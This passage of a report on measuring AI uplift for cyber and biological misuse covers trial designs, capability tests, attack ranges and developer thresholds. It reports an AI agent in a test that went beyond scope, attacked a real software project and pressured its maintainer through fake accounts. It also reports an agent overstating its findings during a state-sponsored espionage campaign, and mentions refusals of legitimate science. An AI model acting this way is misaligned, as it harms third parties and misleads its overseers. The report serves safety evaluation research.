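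A larger comparison comes from NeuroGrid, a 72-hour contest with 36 challenges. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that the 120 teams using AI agents under human oversight completed challenges at a significantly higher rate than the 958 teams of people alone. Teams chose whether to use AI, so those that did may already have been more skilled or committed. The organiser, Hack The Box, which also sells cybersecurity training, concludes that the advantage will come from human-in-the-loop workflows and teams fluent in AI, but the contest compared supervised agents with people, so it is a poor test of whether the supervision helped.

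AI can also help defenders. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, a 2025 study, people with little experience of network data were significantly better at detecting intrusions when they worked with a language model. Sperisen and colleagues make a related point about their own results, which come from undefended systems.

### Grading tasks by human time

Most measurements of cyber agents don't test people and AI working together, but they still use human skill to measure how difficult tasks are. The UK AI Security Institute has sorted tasks by the experience they require, and in 2025 it tested the first model to complete some tasks that typically require more than ten years of experience. It also grades each task by how long an expert would need. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains the method.

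The institute timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates of how long the rest would take. It then ran each model on all the tasks and used the success rates to calculate a time horizon, which is the length of task that the model should complete 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes, measured by how long the tasks would take an expert, not how long the model worked.

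In November 2025 the institute estimated that the horizon of the best models doubled every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. If growth is exponential, the horizon after t months is:

horizon = starting horizon × 2^(t / doubling time)

Going from 16 minutes to eight hours is a 30-fold increase, or about 4.9 doublings. That would take a little over three years at the slower rate and just under two years at the faster one.

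Models soon exceeded both estimates. The test suite has only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt. Because there were so few long tasks, and few experts had been timed on them, the institute could no longer tell how long the models' horizons were. It had also capped the number of tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes) to keep results comparable. Without the cap, success rates were so high that it could not calculate a horizon.

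A time horizon cannot be used to calculate U or S. The expert's time shows how hard a task is, but it is not a score for people working alone under the same conditions as the model. It also does not show whether an expert with the model would do better than the model alone.

### Agents against whole networks

The institute also uses cyber ranges, simulated networks where an agent has to complete a long series of connected steps. As TechInformed reported, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that AI could not reliably carry out long, multi-stage attacks without people. Tests within the year made that conclusion outdated.

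In one range, The Last Ones, agents must carry out a 32-step attack on a small corporate network. A newer version of Claude Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete the institute's other range, Cooling Tower, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Both networks were undefended, and the agents started with access to them.

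Agents perform better with higher token limits as well as with better models. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. The person running the agent needed no particular technical skill to get this gain.

The newest results, from December 2026, concern a harder range called Zero Energy. According to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the network had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the figures:

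| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence of reliability on this one network. An agent with a 75% chance of success on each run would succeed twelve times in a row only about 3% of the time. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

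The conditions favoured the models. The institute had switched off their cyber safeguards, so the results do not show how the public versions would perform. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A real defender might notice an intruder during a 15-hour attack and cut off its access.

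Models also fail more often in tests on real software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the model-evaluation company Irregular, found that GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges in one such test, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none in the top category. Its predecessor had scored between 14% and 17% in the first three categories.

Some developers now define danger by what an AI can do alone. Under OpenAI's safety framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected, real-world critical systems without human intervention. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. An uplift trial cannot settle whether a model meets either criterion. The UK institute said its Zero Energy results support OpenAI's view that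 both Astra models have reached the Critical level.

### The 2025 espionage campaign

The best-known real case of agentic misuse predates these tests. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code to try to spy on about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The group succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six critical decision points in each campaign.

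*The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks*, an analysis by the policy research institute IAPS, describes the operation as apparently the first publicly known case of AI autonomously carrying out multi-step attacks on well-defended targets in the real world. It adds that the operation's impact is unknown.

Some security researchers were sceptical because Anthropic had not published the technical traces that would let other defenders check its account or look for the same intruders. The company also sells AI for cyber defence, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. But it also reported failures that made the AI look less impressive. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes claimed to have login details that didn't work, so people still had to check its results.

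The figure of 80 to 90% is also hard to interpret. If it is a share of the actions taken, it is a poor measure of how much the people mattered, because an agent can take thousands of small steps while a person makes the one decision that determines whether the attack succeeds. In the study by Yu and colleagues, a single instruction to try a different system could make the difference between stalling and getting inside.

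Even so, an uplift trial with novices does not measure the kind of work the spies did. A participant in such a trial has to ask a chatbot good questions, understand the answers, spot the mistakes and carry out the advice. Someone who chooses a target and approves an agent's next step does much less of this, so skill at using a chatbot matters little. The spies did need other skills to build the system that let Claude work through an attack with little supervision. By April 2026, RAND could use Claude Code with simple prompts and no such system, though its challenges were much easier targets than a defended company.

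### An attack that nobody requested

In July 2026 an agent attacked a real software project although no one had asked it to. The UK's AI Security Institute was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on a challenge that required only retrieving a flag from a simulated network. According to the institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), the model tried to get malicious code into the real project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The attempt caused no real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. The testers had given it internet access and disabled its cyber safeguards, and Out-Law reports that they had not explicitly told the agents what they were forbidden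 to do online. The rate of nine in 43 is therefore weak evidence about ordinary use, but the institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the incident as one of several across the sector. Because the testers wanted an attack on a simulated network and the model chose a real target by itself, the incident falls under autonomous harm, for which no uplift can be computed.

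## Do trials with human users understate the risk?

In several of the experiments described so far, people with an AI scored lower than the AI alone. If attackers face the same gap, a human-uplift trial may show less than they could achieve with the same model. The argument has four steps:

1. A human-uplift trial measures how well people perform when they use an AI.
2. On some tasks, the AI performs better alone than those people do with it.
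3. An attacker can choose whichever way of working succeeds most often.
4. On those tasks, the trial's team score is therefore a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve.

If the attacker's only options are to work with the AI or to leave it to work alone, then:

attacker's best score = max(team score, AI-alone score)

A trial with human users understates what the AI can do only when the human-AI team scores lower than the AI alone. If the team scores 65 and the AI alone scores 80, the trial understates the AI's score by 15 points.

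### How well each step holds

Trials with human users measure how people perform with AI assistance, but the kind of assistance depends on the tools. RAND gave its participants chatbots, so they had to carry out the attacks themselves. In the penetration-testing study by Yu and colleagues, participants could have given an agent a goal and left it alone, but they stepped in about 57 times each. A trial like this measures agentic misuse only to the extent that participants choose to let the agent work alone.

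Whether an AI does better alone than with a human user varies by task. GPT-4 alone did better at diagnosis than doctors using it, and AI alone did better than novices using it to answer molecular biology questions, but there was no clear gap when doctors decided on treatment. People working with an agent often got into a part of a practice network that the agent did not reach in its single run alone, and a language model cannot do laboratory work by itself. The argument that trials with human users understate the risk is therefore strongest for digital work that a model can finish alone.

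The claim that an attacker can choose the best way of working is easier to dispute, because the attacker has to know which way is best. Novices in the biology study by Zhang and colleagues were often wrong when they felt certain, and an attacker with the same problem could easily choose wrongly. But deciding once whether to hand a task to the AI takes less judgement than checking every answer, and other people's results can help, such as the report that a coding agent solved RAND's challenges in under an hour. The best option may also be unavailable, since a developer that runs a model on its own servers can refuse requests or close an account.

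Even if every step holds, the trial gives a lower bound only for the same task, model and safeguards. A real attack may be much harder than the test, so the attacker's chance of success could be lower than the trial's figure.

### A project with digital and physical steps

An attacker doesn't have to use one way of working for a whole project. Take a hypothetical project with two digital steps and one physical step. All three have to succeed, and success at one does not change the chance of success at another, so multiplying the three chances gives the chance of completing the project:

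| Who does the work | Digital step 1 | Digital step 2 | Physical step | Whole project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice with AI advice | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 2.5% |
| Agent alone | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0% |
| Agent on the digital steps, novice on the physical one | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 8.1% |

A novice who leaves the digital steps to the agent succeeds 8.1% of the time, more than three times the 2.5% success rate in a trial of ordinary users. Someone who had only that trial and a test of the AI alone, where the success rate is 0%, would probably conclude that the chance of success is 2.5% at most.

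A trial could include people who leave the digital steps to the agent, but its result would average them with everyone else. If one participant in ten did this and the others worked as before, the expected success rate would be 0.9 × 2.5% + 0.1 × 8.1% = 3.1%. In a group of 77, the size of the AI group in Active Site's laboratory trial, the expected number of successes would rise from 1.9 to 2.4, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

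This division of labour already exists in ordinary research. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* (Righetti, Lukosiute and Black) describes agents that can run specialised biological design tools, and early examples of AI directing experiments while people do the laboratory work.

The 8.1% figure assumes that the novice is equally good at the physical step no matter who did the digital ones. A novice who doesn't understand the agent's plan might do worse, and the advantage disappears if success at the physical step falls to about 3% (0.025 / 0.81 = 0.031). A better plan could also raise success at that step, since bad plans stopped more people than poor execution did in the Active Site trial's cloning task.

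The person also has to leave the agent's work alone. If they tried to improve it and instead lowered the chance of success at each digital step from 90% to 70%, the project would succeed 4.9% of the time.

The assumption that the steps are independent matters even more, because people who are good at one step are often good at the others. Suppose that one novice in ten would succeed at all three steps with AI advice, four in ten would succeed at only the digital steps, and the other five would fail at all three. The success rates for the separate steps are still 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, but now 10% of novices complete the project. Handing the digital steps to the agent would lower that to 8.1%. Researchers who test each step separately and multiply the results could badly underestimate what assisted people can do. A trial that follows the same people from start to finish avoids this error.

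The physical step also limits how much a better agent can raise the overall success rate. A perfect agent would raise it only from 8.1% to 10%. If the person's success rate at the physical step rose from 10% to 20%, the overall rate would double to 16.2%.

### Practised attackers, newer models and many agents

Trials usually report an average, but the danger may come from a few people who are unusually good at using AI. Vaccaro and colleagues distinguish average improvement for typical users from worst-case uplift for determined attackers. Righetti explained in his post for METR that a trial measures a model's full ability and its users' skill together. Suppose that 5% of participants are practised users who succeed 40% of the time, and the rest succeed 3% of the time. The overall success rate would be about 5%, far below the practised users' 40%.

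Anthropic saw how much the user's skill matters when people tested Claude Mythos 5.1 on biological and chemical scenarios. The model tended to offer optimistic plans and readily revised them when challenged. Users who knew how to challenge it caught more of its errors, while others carried the errors forward. Some of its quantities were wrong by a factor of about ten or were guesses. A practised attacker could therefore get more from the model than an average participant, but only if they know enough to doubt it. Not every attacker does, and some may be less capable than the students who volunteer for trials.

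Models also improve faster than researchers can test them with people. Developers typically have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. According to METR, the Active Site trial took a team of four more than a year. Righetti thinks developers can reasonably test some models after release, provided the decision is reversible. If a trial finds a problem with a closed model, the developer can tighten its safeguards, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. The UK AI Security Institute estimates that open-weight models are only four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber ability, so by the time a longer trial is published, an open-weight model of similar ability may already be available.

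Attackers can also run many agents at once. If each run has a chance p of success and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of n runs succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An attacker running 100 agents needs only one to succeed. If each agent has an independent 2% chance, the probability that at least one succeeds is 87%. A trial of 100 people who each had the same 2% chance would record about two successes, which might look reassuring.

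This calculation exaggerates the danger when runs fail for the same reason. GPT-5.6 Sol never completed the institute's Zero Energy network, and more runs would help little if it lacked a necessary ability. Failed attempts can also alert a defender. Suppose an attacker makes one attempt after another, each with a 2% chance of success, and each failure has a 5% chance of ending the campaign. However many agents the attacker has, the chance of ever succeeding is at most 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05) = 29%. Running many agents helps least in laboratory work, where every attempt needs materials and somebody's time.

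### Why a trial may overstate the risk

Trials use safe stand-ins for harmful tasks, and Vaccaro and colleagues warn that performance on a stand-in does not always predict performance on the real task. Stand-ins often leave out some of the real task's difficulty. For example, the organisers may supply a working laboratory, or a practice network may have no defenders.

Participants also receive help that an attacker might lack, such as training and a project already divided into tasks. But a determined attacker may work harder than a paid participant, so a trial could understate the risk.

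Removing a model's safeguards for a test can also bias the result either way. The people who tested Mythos 5.1 for Anthropic generally used an early version without its usual safety training. Most customers use a different version. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two names refer to one underlying model, and that only Fable, the version open to everyone, has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. A test without safeguards therefore overstates what an ordinary customer could do, though it is the right test of what could happen if the safeguards failed or someone stole the model. Such a test could also understate the risk, because Anthropic thinks the poor scientific judgement its testers noticed may be more pronounced in the version without safety training.

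The lower-bound argument depends on AI-alone scores, which have their own bias. A model can score far higher than experts on an exam without being able to replace them on a project. On the Virology Capabilities Test, Mythos 5.1 scored 58% and human experts 22%. But when biology experts worked through misuse scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 to 4, their median rating was 2, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. Two chemistry experts considered it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. No expert Anthropic consulted had yet rated a model as highly as a world-leading specialist.

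Real projects also fail for reasons that no trial includes. An attacker may lose interest, fall out with accomplices or attract police attention. If only one project in ten survives such problems, success rates of 4% without AI and 8% with it become 0.4% and 0.8%. The absolute risk is ten times smaller, but U is still 2. These failures distort U only if AI changes how often they happen, for instance by letting one person do work that would otherwise take several.

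Righetti thinks it is unknown whether trials overestimate or underestimate the real effect of AI on biology. The case for underestimation is stronger for cyberattacks, at least in trials that give people only a chatbot, because AI agents have completed whole attacks on practice networks. In biology, whether trials underestimate the risk depends largely on how well people and AI agents could divide a project, which neither the laboratory trials nor the benchmarks have measured.

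### Are novices the right people to study?

Another objection is that many trials recruit the wrong participants. Some critics argue that AI will help experts before novices, because experts know what to ask and can recognise a bad answer. If so, a trial with novices would reveal the risk too late. Past attackers have often had scientific training. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had members with graduate degrees in chemistry and biology. The FBI concluded that a senior biodefence researcher carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States.

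The usual reply is that novices far outnumber experts. Suppose one person in a million wants to kill on a large scale. That would be 300 people in a population of 300 million, but only 0.2 among 200,000 people with doctorates in biology. For the two groups to be equally dangerous, each expert would have to be 1,500 times as likely as a novice to succeed. This is possible if a novice's chance is close to zero, and an expert who succeeded might also do more damage. The calculation assumes that the wish to do harm is equally common in both groups, but nobody knows whether it is. It also leaves out people in between, such as someone with a biology degree and a lot of practice with AI.

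In his post for METR, Righetti calls for trials with experts but expects them to be much harder to run. Experts are difficult to recruit, and success is harder to define for new research than for an established procedure. The work also needs closer oversight because its results could be dangerous.

A small exercise gives some idea of what AI does for trained people. Anthropic had five biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using language models, spend 16 hours planning how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two teams had a specialist in plant diseases, and three had a general microbiologist. The specialist teams scored slightly higher overall than the generalist teams, but graders could not reliably tell them apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure.

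This suggests that AI narrows the gap between generalists and specialists, but every team had the model, so the exercise cannot show by how much. Seven of the nine participants who gave a view thought they could not have completed the task without the model. Their opinion is some evidence of uplift, but weaker evidence than a comparison with people who tried the task without it.

### How developers word their thresholds

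Whether a trial's result can mislead a developer depends on how the developer defines a dangerous model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the current version on 2 December. It has four thresholds:

| Threshold | When a model crosses it | What the wording describes |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | It can significantly help people with a basic technical background to make or obtain such weapons and use them | Help to people |
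| Novel chemical or biological weapons | With it, a well-resourced team could do work that would otherwise require one of a few hundred leading specialists | A model that replaces an expert on a human team |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | It could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe substantially more likely | What the model does itself |
| Automated research | It could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in pace, plausibly because of automation | What the model does itself, or the pace of progress |

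The policy's baseline for the novel-weapons team is what that team could do with the best AI of 2023. It describes a realistic team as having millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, so novices are the wrong participants for testing this threshold. The policy has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, the field in which agents come closest to working alone, although Anthropic tests its models' cyber abilities before release.

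The other two companies also describe some risks in terms of help. In January 2026, Vaccaro and colleagues quoted OpenAI's wording on models that "provide meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices who want to create biological threats. "Counterfactual" means compared with what those novices could do without the model, so this is close to a definition of uplift. Vaccaro and colleagues also quoted a promise by Google, whose AI laboratory is Google DeepMind, to track assistance with "high impact cyber attacks". OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity, by contrast, concerns what a model can do itself.

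A threshold about help can still cover agents, because an agent that completes two steps of a novice's project has helped the novice. But a company that tests the threshold only with a trial of ordinary users and a test of the model alone could miss the 8.1% in the hypothetical project. Vaccaro and colleagues also complain that companies test their promises in incompatible ways, which makes the results hard to compare.

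The evidence behind a decision differs by threshold. For known weapons, Anthropic could not be fully certain whether Mythos 5.1 had crossed the threshold, so it treated the model as though it had. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long agentic virology tasks, above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. An uplift trial that underestimated the risk could do little harm here, because Anthropic has already applied the protections required for a model that crosses the threshold.

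An underestimate would matter more for novel weapons. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed the threshold for these weapons, citing weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only someone with considerable expertise would catch. The evidence included the expert ratings, the crop exercise and automated tests of the model alone. One test compared the model with 57 skilled people at predicting and designing the behaviour of RNA sequences. Anthropic had found the decision difficult for the earlier Mythos 5, but judged that it also fell short of the threshold. It still thought that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

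For the newest model, Mythos 5.2, the company again relied partly on what people achieved with it. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results from the system card. In two exercises with 16 participants each, 13 people in one and 14 in the other said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for work done with Claude Opus 5.5. Yet no submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overestimated how original its ideas were.

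Estimates like these are weaker evidence than a comparison with a control group, because nobody tried the task without AI. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 is below the novel-weapons threshold but wants Anthropic to state what score would have put the model above it. He also doubts that the method would detect a sudden jump in ability in advance.

Anthropic does test agentic misuse directly in another field, by having a model plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign. A version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range associated with one of the company's thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the campaign's targets were simulated people. It found a similar version of Opus 5.5 slightly less capable than Mythos 5.1 on the same test. This kind of test measures what the AI can do alone, which the lower-bound argument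 depends on, but it cannot show whether a skilled propagandist would make the campaign more effective.

In its argument about misaligned AI, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims, among other things, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that other measures would probably prevent a catastrophe. Trials with human users provide little evidence about any of these claims.

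Anthropic could meet the automated-research threshold if people and models together doubled the pace of progress, even if no model could replace its researchers. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that doubling means twice the progress in AI abilities, not twice the output of each researcher. The policy also counts a doubling that the company expects but has not yet observed.

That provision mattered in November. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Anthropic said in the system card for Mythos 5.2 that it believed the model had not met the threshold, though it was uncertain. A day later, the company stated in a financial filing that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the card concerns one model and the filing concerns the company's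 research as a whole. METR (2026) assessed the model and thought it unlikely that it could fully automate AI research. Mowshowitz objected to the card's conclusion because METR had recently estimated that AI was making research at Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast.

If a threshold counts expected progress, a company can apply it before the newest model has been tested. The two weapons thresholds don't count expected progress. In his post for METR, Righetti advises companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows that they are needed, since building them can take months. He adds that using them early gives developers time to reduce false alarms, in which a model refuses legitimate scientific questions.

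## Test designs that cover both assisted and agentic misuse

In January 2026, Vaccaro and colleagues proposed that every uplift study score the same tasks under three conditions: people alone, the AI alone, and people using the AI through the interface they would have in real life.

Comparing people with and without AI gives U. Comparing AI-assisted people to the AI alone shows whether they improved its work, passed it on unchanged or made it worse. Comparing the AI alone to unassisted people shows whether the model could replace them, which matters most for agentic misuse.

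The usual two groups would have shown Zhang and colleagues only the novices' gain on biology questions, not their shortfall against the models.

A reviewer on PREreview, a site for comments on new research papers, praised the proposal but pointed out two gaps. The proposal treats tasks as separate units, although an attacker could split a harmful project into steps that each look harmless. Short laboratory sessions also don't cover attackers who work with a model for weeks.

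In projects that mix digital and physical work, the three conditions could also miss the combination in the earlier three-step example, where an agent did the digital steps and a novice did the physical one. An AI alone scores zero on anything that requires hands, and an ordinary user may never think of letting an agent make the decisions.

### Five arms

A five-arm design would cover these cases. It goes beyond the proposal by Vaccaro and colleagues, and no published trial has run all five arms together.

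| Arm | Threat it represents | Mistake if it is missing | In the three-condition proposal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | What an attacker can do without AI | Crediting AI with successes that people would have had anyway | Yes |
| Ordinary user with AI | Assisted misuse by someone with average AI skills | Assuming that people can use everything the model knows | Yes |
| Practised user with AI | Assisted misuse by someone who gets the most from AI | Blaming the model for its users' inexperience | Only as a suggested variation |
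| Agent alone, with tools and repeated attempts | Agentic misuse in digital work | Overlooking what an attacker gains by handing over the task | Yes, without the repeated attempts |
| Agent in charge, person as its hands | Agentic misuse in projects with physical steps | Assuming that an agent without hands is harmless | No |

Researchers have often run the internet-only and ordinary-user arms together. Tests of agents alone are common in cybersecurity, but they often use different models from the trials with people. For example, RAND gave its challenges to a newer agent.

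Practised users are harder to study. An AI company employee interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected complete beginners to show little uplift, but thought the same people might succeed after six months of learning about AI. Even within one trial, use of the models over eight weeks ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens per person, as Hong and colleagues report in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

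Organisers could take one pool of novices and randomly give some of them several weeks of practice with AI on unrelated tasks. This would be better than recruiting people who already use AI well, because such people may also be more able or more determined than the rest. None of the large misuse trials published appears to have randomised practice in this way. The practice would make a trial more expensive and give people more time to drop out, and it might still teach them less than a determined attacker could learn in a year.

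In the agent-led arm, the agent plans the work, gives instructions and decides what to do next. The person carries out the instructions and reports what happened. If this arm and the ordinary-user arm use the same model and the same kind of novice, a difference in their results shows how much performance depends on who makes the decisions.

OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes the closest existing experiment, in which GPT-5 tried to improve a harmless, routine procedure for copying DNA. In each of five rounds, the model proposed eight to ten variations of the main reaction, and scientists carried them out and returned the results. The prompts were fixed, and people gave no scientific guidance. The best combination of changes produced 79 times as many correct copies as the original procedure from the same amount of DNA.

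This shows that the arrangement can work, but it is weak evidence about novices, because trained scientists did the physical work. The experiment also had no group trying to improve the procedure without GPT-5. OpenAI thinks the fixed prompts held GPT-5 back, because it kept exploring new ideas instead of refining the best ones. Keeping human judgement out therefore made the result easier to interpret, but probably reduced the improvement GPT-5 achieved.

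Two other harmless experiments suggest how a trial with novices might work. In *Human-AI Co-Embodied Intelligence for Scientific Experimentation and Manufacturing* (2025), a novice in a cleanroom followed live AI instructions through a mixed-reality display and performed about as well as an expert within one session. In *LabApprentice* (2026), an agent controlled a robot arm and asked a human operator to do tasks beyond the arm's reach, such as refills and cable changes. The operator could decline, and the system logged every request.

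A misuse trial could use a similar log to check that people only carried out the AI's instructions. This will sometimes be unclear, since a participant who notices a spoiled sample and replaces it without reporting it has contributed judgement. A supervisor must also be able to stop an unsafe instruction, and each intervention would make the trial less like the threat it represents.

Not every trial needs all five arms. An attack on a computer network involves no physical work, so four arms are enough. In laboratory work, testers can run the agent alone on the digital steps and test the physical steps only in the arms that include people.

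### Keeping the comparison fair

All five arms need the same tasks and scoring. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises organisers to fix the scoring rules before they collect data, remove anything that identifies the source of an answer, and shuffle the answers before grading. Agreement between graders should also be above 0.70 on a reliability scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Blinding will not always work, because a grader may recognise a model's writing style.

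The same guidelines recommend giving the control group an identical interface with the AI features switched off, and recording how long participants actively work. Otherwise, the effects of a better interface or extra effort could be mistaken for the effect of the model's advice. But a real attacker would also benefit from convenience and motivation. Organisers should control for these factors if they want to know what the model itself contributes, but leave them in and measure them if they want to know what access to the product contributes.

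Equal time is harder to define, because an agent may finish in an hour what takes a person a day, or run all night while its user sleeps. One solution is to give every arm the same deadline and report the hours of human work and the cost of running the model separately.

Participants and agents should also have the same tools. In RAND's two studies, participants had chatbots, while the agent could run commands. The model has to stay the same throughout. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that a model began refusing more requests while the team was designing a cybersecurity study, and that the earlier version was no longer available. Developers could prevent this by guaranteeing researchers access to a fixed version.

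Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners in July and August 2025, only one of whom worked for an AI company. The practitioners also raised the problem that participants know whether they have AI. People in the control group may give up early because they feel disadvantaged, which would inflate U. Large bonuses might keep them trying and would better imitate a determined attacker, but would also give them a stronger reason to cheat by using AI. Practitioners suggested an amnesty after the trial, when participants could admit to breaking the rules without penalty and organisers could exclude their data. Those exclusions would weaken the protection of random assignment, so organisers should report results with and without them.

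The number of attempts can distort the comparison even more. Suppose a person and an agent each have a 10% chance of success per attempt. If testers give the person one attempt and the agent 20, and report only whether each ever succeeded, the agent's chance of success is 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%. The agent then looks almost nine times as good as the person, although the two are equally able. Testers should therefore report the average result for each arm, and compare the best results only over equal numbers of attempts.

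The best result matters most when an attacker can recognise it, as when someone breaks into a network and knows that the attempt worked. An attacker with 20 written plans, only two of them workable, may not know which two. If they have to choose at random, their chance of success is still 10%.

### How many people each arm needs

The usual formula for comparing two success rates gives the number of people needed in each arm:

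n = (z_α + z_β)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the success rate without AI and p₂ is the rate with it. The value of z_α depends on the false-alarm rate the organisers accept, which is the chance of reporting a difference when none exists, and is 1.96 for the conventional 5%. The value of z_β depends on power, the chance of detecting a real difference, and is 0.84 for 80% power and 1.645 for 95%.

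Vaccaro and colleagues recommend at least 95% power to detect the smallest effect that would matter for safety, and give a U of 5 as an example. They argue that missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. If 5% of people succeed without AI, a U of 5 means that 25% succeed with it:

n = (1.96 + 1.645)² × (0.0475 + 0.1875) / 0.20² ≈ 76

This is about the size of each group in the Active Site trial. Detecting a rise from 5% to 10% takes far more people, even at 80% power:

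n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.0475 + 0.09) / 0.05² ≈ 430

The guidelines disagree with Vaccaro and colleagues about false alarms. They recommend a limit of 0.5% for new claims about the effects of AI, because early studies set precedents and researchers have many ways to analyse the same data. This raises the numbers again:

| Rise in success rate | 80% power, 5% false alarms | 95% power, 5% false alarms | 95% power, 0.5% false alarms |
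|---|---|---|---|
| 5% to 25% | 46 | 76 | 116 |
| 5% to 15% | 137 | 227 | 347 |
| 5% to 10% | 430 | 715 | 1,090 |

The case for accepting more false alarms is stronger when a test informs a decision about safeguards, because a company can relax an unnecessary safeguard later. A stricter limit on false alarms suits a general scientific claim that AI improves performance. Reporting the full confidence interval lets readers apply either standard.

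These figures are approximate, especially at low success rates. The formula assumes the results follow a smooth bell curve, but a group of 76 with a 5% success rate would have only about four successes. A common correction for this raises 76 to about 86 and 430 to about 470.

A wrong guess about the control group's success rate matters more. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and about 75 people per arm would have given 90% power to detect that difference. Only 6.6% of the control group finished. Detecting a U of 5 takes about 76 people per arm if the control group's success rate is 5%, but about 470 if it is 1%.

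Earlier trials were often much smaller. Vaccaro and colleagues list two by Anthropic with eight and ten people per condition. If a trial with ten people per condition recorded only success or failure, a standard exact test would detect a rise in the success rate from 5% to 25% about one time in twenty. Scores on a scale carry more information, so trials that use them need fewer people.

At 76 people per arm, the four arms with people would need 304 participants. But the differences among the arms that use AI will probably be smaller than the difference between AI and no AI. If ordinary users succeed 25% of the time and practised users 40%, detecting the difference at 80% power takes about 150 people per arm. Repeated runs of an agent cost less than human participants, at least for digital work, but 150 runs on one task measure only the agent's reliability on that task.

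When a trial finds no significant difference, Vaccaro and colleagues want researchers to test whether it can rule out an effect large enough to matter. The Active Site trial's confidence interval, for example, rules out a fivefold gain.

Romero-Severson and colleagues, who ran the Los Alamos pilot, would abandon statistical power as a goal. They argue that people differ too much in aptitude and motivation, and that researchers learn more by recording in detail where each person succeeds or gets stuck. These records help explain a result. But random assignment is meant to deal with differences between people, and without enough participants nobody can tell whether the AI or luck produced the result.

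### Safe stand-ins for harmful tasks

Larger groups do not help if the task is a poor substitute for the real threat. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest five requirements, in order of importance:

1. The task must be safe, even if a novice makes a mistake or combines the materials wrongly.
2. Few or no people should be able to complete it without AI, which leaves room for a gain.
3. It should resemble what the attacker in question would have to do, with similar equipment.
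4. Participants who fail one part should still be able to attempt the next.
5. Measurements should determine success, with as little as possible left to an observer's opinion.

Their own task did not meet the second requirement, because people without AI could mostly complete it, though experts had helped those who got stuck. They suggest making such tasks harder with time limits, missing materials or mislabelled samples. But artificial obstacles can make a task less realistic, and U may then partly measure how well AI helps with those obstacles.

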